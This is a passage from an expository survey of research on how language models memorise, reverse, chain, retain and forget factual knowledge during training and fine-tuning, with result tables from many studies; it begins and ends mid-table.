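| The link between person and major | 0 | 0 |

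The loss on new wording can exceed the baseline because a model that confidently gives a wrong answer does worse than one that spreads its guesses evenly.

Real models can come close to the last two rows. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained two small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with either one fixed biography per person or five. They then checked how often each model got the first token of an answer right (in per cent):

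| Model and biographies per person | Training text | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, one | 95.8 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M, five | 95.4 | 94.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, one | 96.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, five | 95.8 | 95.1 |

The models with one biography per person did slightly better on the training text. Only tests with new wording showed that they had stored little they could use elsewhere. Even the 14% to 15% probably includes many guesses, because many of the universities' names begin with "University". Pythia-160M also went through a plateau in this experiment, which supports Zucchet and colleagues' result.

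A model's score on new questions can keep rising after its training score has levelled off. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), models with 20 to 210 million weights scored close to 99% early on, on both the biographies and the questions in their training data. Their scores on unseen questions rose slowly to about 80% over 100 epochs, so a test early in training would have made them look much more like memorisers than they turned out to be. The models were quicker to learn to answer questions about people with extra biographies, but this difference had nearly disappeared by the end.

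The gap can also open late in training. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained models on strings from an invented grammar, so they could calculate the best score possible without memorising. A model that guesses evenly among all the tokens needs 35.4 bits per string, and one that knows the grammar perfectly needs 20.9. At first, the bits needed for training strings and new strings both fell towards 20.9. In the larger models, training strings then dropped below 20.9 bits, which is only possible with memorisation, while new strings became harder to predict. The smallest model stayed near 20.9 on both.

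Zucchet and colleagues also tracked the loss on the attributes of 16,000 people who never appeared in training. This loss rose above the baseline soon after the plateau ended, so the model began to make confident errors about unseen people at about the time it began to learn about the people in its data. It was still less confident about the unseen people than about those in its data.

### Combining facts long after memorising them

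A model can recall two facts however they are worded and still fail to combine them. To name Ingrid Solbakk's country of birth without writing out the steps, it has to recall internally that she was born in Oslo and then that Oslo is in Norway. In some experiments, models learned to do this only long after they had fitted their training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking" and first described it in models trained on small algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic.

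Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, looked for grokking in invented facts. They made up 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random relations to others, for a total of 40,000 facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all of these. For 95% of the facts, they also included some of the two-step combinations, an average of 7.2 per fact. The remaining 5% appeared only on their own.

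After about 14,000 steps, the model got over 99% of its training data right. It got at most 9.2% of new combinations right, even when they used only the 95% of facts that had also appeared in combinations during training. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of these new combinations right. Even after 2 million steps, it had not learned to combine the facts that had appeared only on their own.

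The delay depended on how many combinations the training data contained. With 18 combinations for each single fact, almost all of those possible, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not change the relative delay. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), which applies the idea to real-world facts, estimates that models of this type need a ratio of at least about 3.6 for slow generalisation. Ordinary text probably states far fewer combinations than that for most facts.

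Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much a model has to store. In the main experiment, a model that memorises every combination has to store about 314,000 items, while a model that looks up one fact and then the other needs the 40,000 single facts and at most one further copy of each. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay gradually favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, which is consistent with this explanation.

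Lack of capacity can't explain the switch. At about 11 bits each, all 314,000 items come to 3.4 million bits, while a model of this size could hold around 200 million bits by Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. In their experiments on web text, generalisation improved as the data outgrew the model's capacity, but here it appeared when the data would fill less than 2% of that capacity.

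### Why some combinations never work

Wang and colleagues examined the network's layers and found why the model failed on facts that had appeared only on their own. The lower layers find the linking entity (Oslo, in the example), and the upper layers then look up the fact about it (Norway). The upper layers therefore need their own copy of that fact, but training leads them to store one only if the fact has served as the second step of some combination.

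This explanation also covers a task on which the model did succeed. Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two entities, for instance by age. The model again generalised late, but this time it could also compare entities using facts it had seen only on their own. A comparison needs two independent facts, so the lower layers can look up both at once, and one copy of each is enough.

Later experiments have confirmed the pattern and made it more precise. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the two steps separately:

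| Fact used in the first step | Fact used in the second step | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in combinations | Trained in combinations | Learned late |
| Trained only on its own | Trained in combinations | Learned later still |
| Trained in combinations | Trained only on its own | Never learned |
| Trained only on its own | Trained only on its own | Never learned |

Ye and colleagues also removed certain facts from the second step of every training combination but kept them in the first step. The model then failed on new combinations that needed those facts in the second step, so training on a fact in the first step was not enough for the model to use it in the second.

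However, the failure is not a fixed limit of the architecture. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) showed the model each individual fact a second time with a meaningless token in front, which moved the fact to the position it would have as a second step. With 200 entities, the model eventually combined even the facts that had never appeared in a combination. This worked only if the other 95% of facts also appeared in the new format, which suggests that the model needs a link between that format and the combinations it was trained on. With the original 2,000 entities, accuracy was still below 100% when training ended.

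Another remedy is to reuse the same layers for both steps, so that both use one copy of each fact. With this change, Wang and colleagues' models learned to handle the missing combinations, though slowly, and Zhang and colleagues' models succeeded consistently on all four kinds. According to Venuto and Venuto, the models in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), which run the same layers repeatedly, can also handle longer chains than those in their training data if they run for more rounds.

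### What a late rise in accuracy can hide

A late rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned to reason in two steps. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained models with shared layers and found that, in the standard setting, the linking entity could be read from the middle layers. When they added training combinations that used the held-back facts only in the second step, accuracy still rose late, but the linking entity no longer appeared in the middle layers when the models answered correctly. This means the models were getting those answers some other way.

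The difference showed up when the models were taught 2,000 new facts. Models that had found the linking entity could often use a new fact in the first step straight away, but needed long further training or many more examples to use one in the second. Models that had found their answers another way memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones at all.

The delay is also not a sign of deeper learning. When He and colleagues added combinations that used the held-back facts in both positions, the models learned to combine them within 300,000 steps instead of about a million. These models worked the same way internally as the slower ones and did equally well with new facts. In arithmetic, Song and Ye found that small models generalised with no delay even when they had room to memorise the training data. A consistent delay began at roughly the model size where models fitted random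 labels faster than they learned the rule. Song and Ye did not test facts, but their result suggests that the length of a delay mostly reflects how quickly a model can memorise compared with how quickly it can find the pattern.

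## Asking for newly taught facts in ways the training never showed

Pretrained models fine-tuned on new facts can often answer reworded questions about them, but they mostly fail when a question reverses a new fact or combines it with another new one. Unlike a model trained from scratch on invented facts, which has learned little else, a pretrained model has already read about mothers, composers and cities in many wordings, so one might expect it to do more with a new fact than repeat it.

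### Facts that run in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The name came first in 30 of the facts, and the description came first in another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

When a question used new words but kept the training order, the largest model (175 billion weights) gave the correct name 96.7% of the time and the correct description 50.0% of the time. The descriptions are longer, so they are harder to match exactly. When the question reversed the order, the model got 0.0% of names and 0.1% of descriptions right. Accuracy on reversed questions did not improve when the training set included 30 more facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such facts are reversible. It was also no better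 with smaller models, Llama models or a training set about ten times as large.

These scores are below the 3.3% expected from picking one of 30 names at random. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and found that this happened because the fine-tuned model always favoured names it had been trained to produce, whatever the question. A score near zero therefore partly reflects this bias, and doesn't on its own show that the model has no link from the description to the name.

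Comparing probabilities gives better evidence. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one. They did this for four model sizes with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. The correct name was slightly less probable than the random one in 11 of them, although even a weak link from description to name should have made it more probable.

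Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training objective causes this failure. If the name comes first, the model learns to predict the description from the name. It never has to predict the name from the description, so training doesn't encourage it to store the link in that direction. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch on biographies.

The effect may also occur with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the same pairs, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. As with the *Pride and Prejudice* test, this is weaker evidence because GPT-4's training data is private. OpenAI may also have trained the model to withhold personal information.

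Several changes to training reduce the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the fine-tuning data of a model with a billion weights and raised its success rate from near zero to 50%. They see this as a way to make models learn higher-level rules.

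Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) are more sceptical in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They compared two training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in, and found that reversal worked only if training explicitly made the model predict the entity that answers the reversed question. Their probes suggest that the model then stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries. If the same is true of the other remedies, they teach the model a second fact instead of a more flexible version of the first.

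### The same facts in the prompt

Models can reverse a fact that is in their prompt. When Berglund and colleagues tested this, every size of GPT-3 reversed the statement correctly at least 96% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole training set, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. It answered nearly all the reversed celebrity questions correctly when the set was in its prompt, and almost none after fine-tuning. So the model can reverse facts, but not those stored by ordinary fine-tuning.

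They also built a richer fact set from a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". The training set had 2,200 short articles, and the tests covered rewording, reversal and two-step deduction. Putting the facts in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, but this time the fine-tuned model reversed some facts at a rate above chance.

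Lampinen and colleagues think that related facts gave the model another way to find the answer. A model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can associate eagles with birds without reversing either statement. A set of related facts can therefore make a model look better at reversal than it is.

The hardest test covered categories for which the training articles gave only the parent category, so the model had to work out everything else from that. Putting the facts in the prompt helped very little on this test, so a fine-tuned model's failure on a hard deduction doesn't always mean it stored the facts badly.

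Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training data in its prompt and write rewordings, reversals and other inferences. Adding these to the training set improved fine-tuning a lot, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than one with the facts in its prompt. This is a practical way to teach facts, and it adds no information that the original data didn't imply. But the instructions for writing the inferences included examples of reversed statements, so reversal was no longer missing from the training.

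### Near-perfect recall, little chaining

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can use facts they recall almost perfectly. They call the difference between recall and use the "knowing–using gap". The facts are real but obscure, and come from a biomedical database and a database of academic papers. Before being trained on these facts, six models from the Qwen and Llama families correctly answered only 3.8% to 6.0% of questions about them.

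The researchers taught each model 1,000 facts as single questions, using a rank-8 LoRA for 50 epochs. One training question asks which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3), and another asks which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The chaining test then asks which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in the embryo. These are the results in per cent, including those of a "patching" test explained below:

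| Model | Biomedical: recall | Chaining | Chaining, patched | Academic: recall | Chaining | Chaining, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 | 99.1 | 4.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 54.2 | 98.6 | 5.2 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 | 98.2 | 6.8 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 | 97.5 | 8.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 40.4 | 97.4 | 6.4 | 24.0 |
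| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 | 97.5 | 7.2 | 22.2 |

The models did much better, at 77% to 98%, on questions that asked what two entities have in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. These questions are easier than they look because the models were trained to give the same protein as the answer for each drug alone, so a model can answer correctly by recalling a single fact.

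Asking the Qwen models to reason in two written steps raised their chaining scores on the biomedical facts to 13.2%, 28.8% and 39.0%, in order of model size. Allen-Zhu and Li's models scored far higher on comparisons, at 98% or more, when the models wrote out the attributes first. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because it counted any response without the label "Answer:" as wrong. The same instruction cut scores on the shared-entity questions from nearly 80% to between 24% and 40%, so 50 epochs of training on bare answers may have made the models worse at following a format.

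### How far use lags behind recall

To measure how quickly models learn to recall and chain facts, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned them separately for each question, for 30 epochs, on only the facts needed to answer it. With LoRA, four of the models could recall the facts after about 10 or 11 epochs on average. When they learned to chain the facts, it took about 15 to 17 epochs, and by the end they could answer only 30% to 33% of the chaining questions. Full fine-tuning was faster, taking two to three epochs for recall and four to eight for chaining, and the final chaining scores were between 30% and 61%.

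The real lag could be longer. A run counted as successful only if the answer stayed correct for ten epochs in a row, so a model that began to succeed after about epoch 21 of 30 counted as a failure. The two averages also cover different runs, since the recall average includes runs in which chaining never worked.

The chaining scores in these small runs are probably too high. In the embryo example, the model trains on only two answers, a protein and a drug, and the test asks for a drug. A model that merely tends to give one of its trained answers could easily name the right one. When Dai and colleagues varied the number of facts, a model taught 10 facts got two of five chaining questions right, but models taught 100 or more scored only 8% to 18%.

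In the runs with 1,000 facts, the models' ability to chain facts barely changed once recall was nearly perfect. Dai and colleagues explain that the loss is then close to zero, so training hardly changes the model. The training data also contained no two-step combinations, so nothing in the training rewarded combining facts. In the experiments by Wang, Yue and colleagues, the models that learned to chain facts late in training had thousands of these combinations in their data.

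### Moving a stored fact to another layer

The patching test looks for facts that the model has stored but doesn't use. As a transformer processes a question, each layer updates an internal state for every token. Dai and colleagues ran the model on a chaining question and copied the state of the first entity ("embryo") at one layer. They then reran the question, replacing the entity's state at a different layer with the copy. They call this self-patching because the copied state comes from the model's own processing of the same question. If the answer becomes correct, the model already had the necessary information, but in a layer where the rest of the computation couldn't use it.

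The researchers tried every pair of layers and counted a question as recovered if any pair produced the right answer. This raised chaining success to between 32% and 54% on the biomedical facts and between 18% and 31% on the academic ones. In runs where chaining eventually worked, patching often revealed the fact before then. When Llama-3.1-8B first recalled the facts, it could answer 12% of these chaining questions unaided, but patching some pair of layers fully restored the answer in 73% of cases.

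A model with 36 layers has 1,296 pairs of layers to try, so one of them may produce the right answer by chance. As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted the state of an entity from an unrelated question, which recovered only 15% to 19% of the answers in the Qwen models. However, they copied each control state only into the layer it came from, which allowed at most 36 attempts per question. A comparison of positions is more convincing. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorised its facts but never chained them, patching the entity's tokens recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% for a random position.

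Dai and colleagues avoided having to choose among many pairs by adding a second training loss, which makes the entity's state halfway through the network resemble its state three-quarters of the way through. They trained only on single facts and tested without patching. The success rate for chaining facts rose from 8.5% to 16.6% and from 9.6% to 18.7% in the two smaller Qwen models, but only from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7% in the two smaller Llama models. Applying the same loss to the tokens just before the entity gave no gain.

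These results suggest that some chaining failures come from where in the network a fact becomes available. This agrees with the finding that, in models trained from scratch, the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. Copying a late state back to a middle layer lets the model pass it through some of the same layers again, much as reusing layers does. But copying an early state forward to a middle layer also helped, which this doesn't explain. Even with the best pair for each question, about half to two-thirds of the biomedical questions and more than two-thirds of the academic ones still failed. The test doesn't show whether the model had stored the facts for those questions in a form it could ever combine.

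### One repeated statement or many wordings

Dai and colleagues gave each fact a single training question. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether more varied training makes a fact easier to use. They taught Qwen3 models one invented fact at a time, and most of the facts contradict common knowledge. One fact is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model would need to use this fact to answer whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

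Each answer received two scores. The strict score requires the right conclusion, in this case that the vessel would melt. The lenient score also accepts an answer that only states the fact. The difference between the two scores shows how often the model can state a fact but not apply it.

The gap was 26 to 28 percentage points when the models were trained on the same statement in two fixed formats, and 3 to 4 points when they were trained on 24 varied examples. The pattern held for models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and for both LoRA and full fine-tuning of the smaller model.

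The varied examples included some consequences of each fact, so they may have taught part of what the test measures. O'Neill and colleagues therefore trained another model on 24 prompts that only restated the fact or asked for it. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. In models trained from scratch on biographies, rewording likewise brought gains that repetition did not.

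A small gap alone doesn't show that a model has learned a fact, because a model that never mentions the fact also has a gap of zero. But here, strict scores on questions that required using the fact were higher after varied training.

The contrast with Dai and colleagues' low chaining scores probably has another cause besides the variety of the training. The Zorvathine question joins a new fact to one the model had already learned, that liquid nitrogen is very cold. The pretraining data presumably contained that older fact in many combinations. Dai and colleagues' questions join two new facts, which models trained from scratch also failed to do.

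### Keeping earlier facts

O'Neill and colleagues also taught the 4-billion-weight model 20 facts in sequence, then asked it about the first 19. The strict score was 1% when the model had learned every fact from repeated statements and 46% when it had learned every fact from varied examples. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

To find out whether this depended on the training of the old facts or of the new ones, they taught the model one fact and then ten others, and varied the two separately. The table shows the strict scores on the original fact, in per cent:

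| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

The training of the original fact made no clear difference. What mattered was how the model learned the later ones.

Many of the facts that seemed lost still affected the models' probabilities. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet in the median case, the statement of that fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. Like the model that always preferred the celebrity names it had been trained on, these models tended to give recently trained answers, so a score of zero doesn't prove the older fact is gone from the weights.

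The experiment has two weaknesses. Training on varied examples changed the weights less than training on repeated statements, so the better retention may come from the smaller changes rather than from variety. O'Neill and colleagues also measured the trace from only one statement per fact and did not show that the model could be made to give the forgotten answers.

### Lists of facts and ordinary documents

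If a model needs variety, it should learn poorly from a bare list of facts, although a person might find a list the easiest to learn from. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to invent 100 events. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a structured list of people, places and other details, then documents in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. The researchers trained Llama and Gemma models on 5% invented text and 95% ordinary web text, then tested them with multiple-choice questions about the events.

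Training on the lists raised scores the least, another case in which the model gained little usable knowledge even though the training loss fell almost to zero. Training on the documents raised scores more.

But Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not separate the effects of format, variety and repetition in this comparison. The training set contained only about 66 lists, far fewer than the number of documents. Because invented text always made up 5% of the mixture, the models saw each list many more times than each document.

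When the researchers left some events out of training entirely, scores on questions about those events also rose, by only slightly less than scores on questions about events in the training data. The models can't have learned those facts from the documents, so part of the improvement must have come from something else, such as overlap between the invented events or patterns in how GPT-4o writes. The researchers had already removed questions that GPT-4o could answer without reading the documents, but that check doesn't detect what a model can guess after reading other documents from the same source.

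### Rote learning with a meaningless token

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found a case in which rote memorisation worked well, although all the results above make it look like a poor way to teach facts. They invented 100 pairs for each of five relations, such as a person and her mother. In the first phase, the model memorised each pair with a new, meaningless token between the two names, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". All pairs of the same relation shared one token. In the second phase, they trained the model for one epoch on half of the pairs, using an ordinary question such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

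The model could then answer questions about the other half, which it had seen only with the token. Across five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on new wordings rose from 38% after the first phase to 75% after the second. The effect appeared in all eight models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion weights.

More memorisation in the first phase led to better results in the second. For the relation between books and authors, three epochs of rote learning led to 35% accuracy on new wordings, six epochs to 89% and ten to 98%. After ten epochs of rote learning, eight epochs of training on a single pair with a single question were enough to reach 75%.

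Wu and colleagues explain that the second phase gives the token a meaning. After that phase, the model's internal state for a name followed by the token was more similar to its state for an ordinary question about the same relation, but not to its state for unrelated text. Because all the pairs share the token, a meaning learned from some of them applies to the rest.

A control without the token supports this. The model memorised the same pairs as two names side by side, then went through the same second phase. The probability of the correct answer rose slightly for the wording used in training, but performance on other wordings did not improve. The memorised pairs shared no element that training on the questions could give a meaning to. In another control, an ordinary sentence replaced the token in the first phase. Learning a second wording then damaged the model's performance on the first,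 and accuracy on new wordings fell.

Part of the improvement occurred because the second phase made the model more likely to produce the answer it had stored with a name, regardless of the question. Wu and colleagues counted a response as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the generated text. When they followed a name with small talk about the weather or weekend plans, the model produced the "correct" answer 3% of the time after the first phase and 26% after the second. The probability of giving the answer immediately, a stricter measure, rose from almost zero to 18% for reworded questions but stayed near zero after small talk, so the model also learned something about the relation.

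This result fits with the failure of Allen-Zhu and Li's model on fixed biographies, where the model could use earlier attributes instead of the name as its cue. In Wu and colleagues' data, only the first name and the token come before the answer, so the model has to tie the answer to the name. Xu and Chen's theorem about one-layer transformers also fits this result. With one shared token, fine-tuning has only one "wording" to cover, and their bound on the error falls to $e^{-n/2}$ for $n$ fine-tuning facts, which is below 1% for ten facts. Real models are much more complex, but the formula shows why a few examples might be enough.

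The experiment also makes it harder to separate memorising a text from knowing a fact. After the first phase, the model mostly failed to answer ordinary questions about a pair, but after the second it usually could, without any further training on that pair. So if a model fails a test with new wording, it can't use the fact at that point, but a little training on other facts may change that.

The facts the model had stored were still tied to the exact names. It could answer questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese if the names stayed in their original form, but not if the researchers translated the names too.

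Rote learning helped much less with harder questions. To test reversal, Wu and colleagues trained the model on the reversed form of some memorised pairs, and it then correctly answered 26% of reversed questions about the other pairs. Accuracy on two-step questions was 14% with 0 to 15 epochs of rote learning and 36% with 20. The multiple-choice score on the same questions did not change between 15 and 20 epochs, so the increase may not reflect better reasoning. With the facts in its prompt, the same model got 100% of the reversed questions and 95% of the two-step questions right.

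## What learning arbitrary facts does to the rest of the model

Li and colleagues concluded from a handful of answers that Llama 3 could fit random strings and keep what it already knew. Researchers who have tested large sets of known facts before and after training mostly find that the model loses some of them. The loss is often 10 to 15 percentage points after training on several thousand new facts, but it depends heavily on what the new facts are about and how the researchers measure it.

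### Mixing known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on real facts, such as people's birthplaces, after sorting the facts by how well the model already knew them. They asked the model about each fact using ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, weakly known if the only right answers were among the random samples, and highly known if the most probable answer was right for all ten prompts.

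They avoided invented facts. New facts are usually about people who already appear in the model's training data, which isn't true of invented people. A false birthplace for a real person may overwrite an old fact instead of adding a new one.

Every training set had 6,142 questions, and the researchers varied the share of unknown facts. They trained all the model's weights for 50 epochs, by which time it got every training question right. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate validation questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Stopping there made the unknown facts nearly harmless, since removing them from the training set hardly changed the test score. Training on to 50 epochs did not. These are the test accuracies in per cent for two of the training sets:

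| Training set and stopping point | All test questions | Highly known | Weakly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only highly known facts, early stop | 40.5 | 98.7 | 9.0 |
| Only highly known facts, 50 epochs | 40.0 | 98.4 | 8.5 |
| Only unknown facts, early stop | 37.5 | 95.6 | 6.5 |
| Only unknown facts, 50 epochs | 25.8 | 55.8 | 12.2 |

The overall score fell by 11.7 points in the last two rows, while accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell by almost 40. The overall score understates the damage because a third of the test questions were unknown to the model from the start, so accuracy on them could not fall, and because gains on weakly known facts offset some of the losses elsewhere.

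Across all the mixtures, a simple formula predicted the test accuracy fairly well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts the model has fitted, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the training set is unknown, fitting all of that half should cost at most 4.2 points. The measured drop from early stopping to 50 epochs was also 4.2 points. The formula does worse at the extreme, since it allows a loss of at most 8.3 points for the all-unknown set.

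Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on kinds of question that the training didn't cover, compared with up to 14 points on those it did. For example, learning where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues think that training the model on answers it has no basis for teaches it to give unfounded answers more generally.

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" did not fully protect the model. Between early stopping and 50 epochs, its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%, so its correct answers fell from 36.3% to 34.4% of all questions.

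### New names matter more than new answers

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, confirmed the loss on three open-weight models but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts of the same kinds that it already knew reliably. Test accuracy peaked at 93% in the first two epochs, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, ended 11 to 12 points lower than when they were trained only on known facts. On facts they had known less reliably, they lost 18 to 19 points.

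To find the cause, the researchers taught the 1.5-billion-weight model which countries invented places are in. Some of the places had plausible names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned up to a million of either kind perfectly. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million plausible names, but by about 4 points after it learned a million random identifiers.

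They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of each plausible name with random ones. The table gives the results for 10,000 places, along with how similar the model's internal states for the new names were to those for real cities before fine-tuning (1 would mean they point in the same direction):

| New place names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
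|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Plausible names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The kind of answer made almost no difference. With a million plausible place names, the loss was 38 points when the answers were real countries and 41 when they were random labels. Li and colleagues attached random answers to familiar questions. Judging by this result, the randomness did not protect the model's older knowledge.

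Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links an internal state $k_x$ for each subject $x$ to an answer. One training step on a new subject $j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by about

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the output direction for answer $y$, $u_{a_j}$ is the direction for the new answer, and $\bar u_j$ is the average direction of the model's current prediction. The first product measures how strongly the step pushes towards the new answer, and the second measures how much of that push reaches the old subject. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. The model still answers "Italy" until "Greece" scores higher, so it should first forget the facts it knew least firmly.

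The experiment fits this account well but doesn't prove it. The model was unlikely to run out of capacity, since a million answers drawn from about 200 countries contain only 7.6 million bits, and a model of this size could store around 3 billion at 2 bits per weight. The habit explanation is also hard to rule out, because all the random identifiers begin with "Loc_" and the model could have learned to answer without a basis only after that prefix. And because the test questions were all about countries, the experiment can't explain the losses that Gekhman and colleagues saw on unrelated kinds of question. It does support their worry about invented facts, since the damage varied about tenfold depending on how the researchers made up the names.

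The team avoided most of the loss by penalising the model during fine-tuning for departing from the output probabilities of a frozen copy, saved after one epoch on known facts. The model still learned 93% of the unknown facts, and accuracy on the test facts ended at 91%, about 2 points below its peak. Penalising changes to the weights instead left accuracy between 80% and 83%. In the experiment with invented places, matching the frozen copy on its 76 most probable tokens at each position was enough, while matching 76 random tokens had no effect. This suggests that the penalty works by keeping wrong answers that are already fairly probable, such as "Greece" for Milan, from becoming more so.

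### New people displace old ones

In Zucchet and colleagues' small models, trained from scratch on invented biographies, the damage came much sooner. They took a model that had learned about 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 16,000 new ones. Its performance on the original people collapsed within roughly the first hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. If each step still used 128 biographies, a hundred steps would cover about three biographies for each of 4,000 new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The model kept some accuracy on the original people even when its average loss on them had risen almost to the no-knowledge baseline.

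The researchers trace part of the problem to the model's confident errors about people it has never seen. Its loss on a new person starts above the baseline, so training must first correct those errors, which damages what the model has stored about other people. Fine-tuning on people already in the model's training data caused no collapse. In a population where 8,000 people appeared more often than the rest, further training on the other 120,000 raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

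Replay, which mixes biographies of the original people into the new training data, helped the model recover more of the old facts by the end of training but did not prevent the initial drop. With 4,000 new people, the sampling weights imply that the original people made up a large share of the biographies, between a third and 97%.

The damage seems to be in the feed-forward layers, where models of this kind store facts. The model's attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and a tiny network with no attention layers showed the same collapse on random pairs. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that training only the feed-forward layers of their smallest model caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. Training only the attention layers did little harm, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

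Lack of space is again an unlikely cause, because the original people's attributes come to about 3.8 million bits, or 4% of what 44 million weights could hold at 2 bits each. Overlap between the new and old names is more plausible, because both presumably come from the same generator.

PaLM 2-S forgot much more slowly. After 5 to 10 epochs on nothing but unknown facts, it still got 95.6% of highly known facts right. Those facts had probably come up far more often in its pretraining than the 32 or so times the small model was trained on each person, which would leave a larger margin before a wrong answer became more likely than the right one. If so, how well a model retains famous facts is a poor guide to how well it retains rarer ones.

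### Steady accuracy and rising surprise

Checking only a model's answers can miss damage that shows up in its probabilities. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to maths problems and tracked its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. In one 20-epoch run with LoRA, perplexity on the solutions to unseen school problems rose to 16, meaning that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of one in 16. It still got over 70% of the final answers right.

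They call this state over-memorisation. To see whether it matters, they compared two checkpoints of a faster run, the second with about 4.5 times the perplexity of the first:

| Test | After 3 epochs (%) | After 10 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
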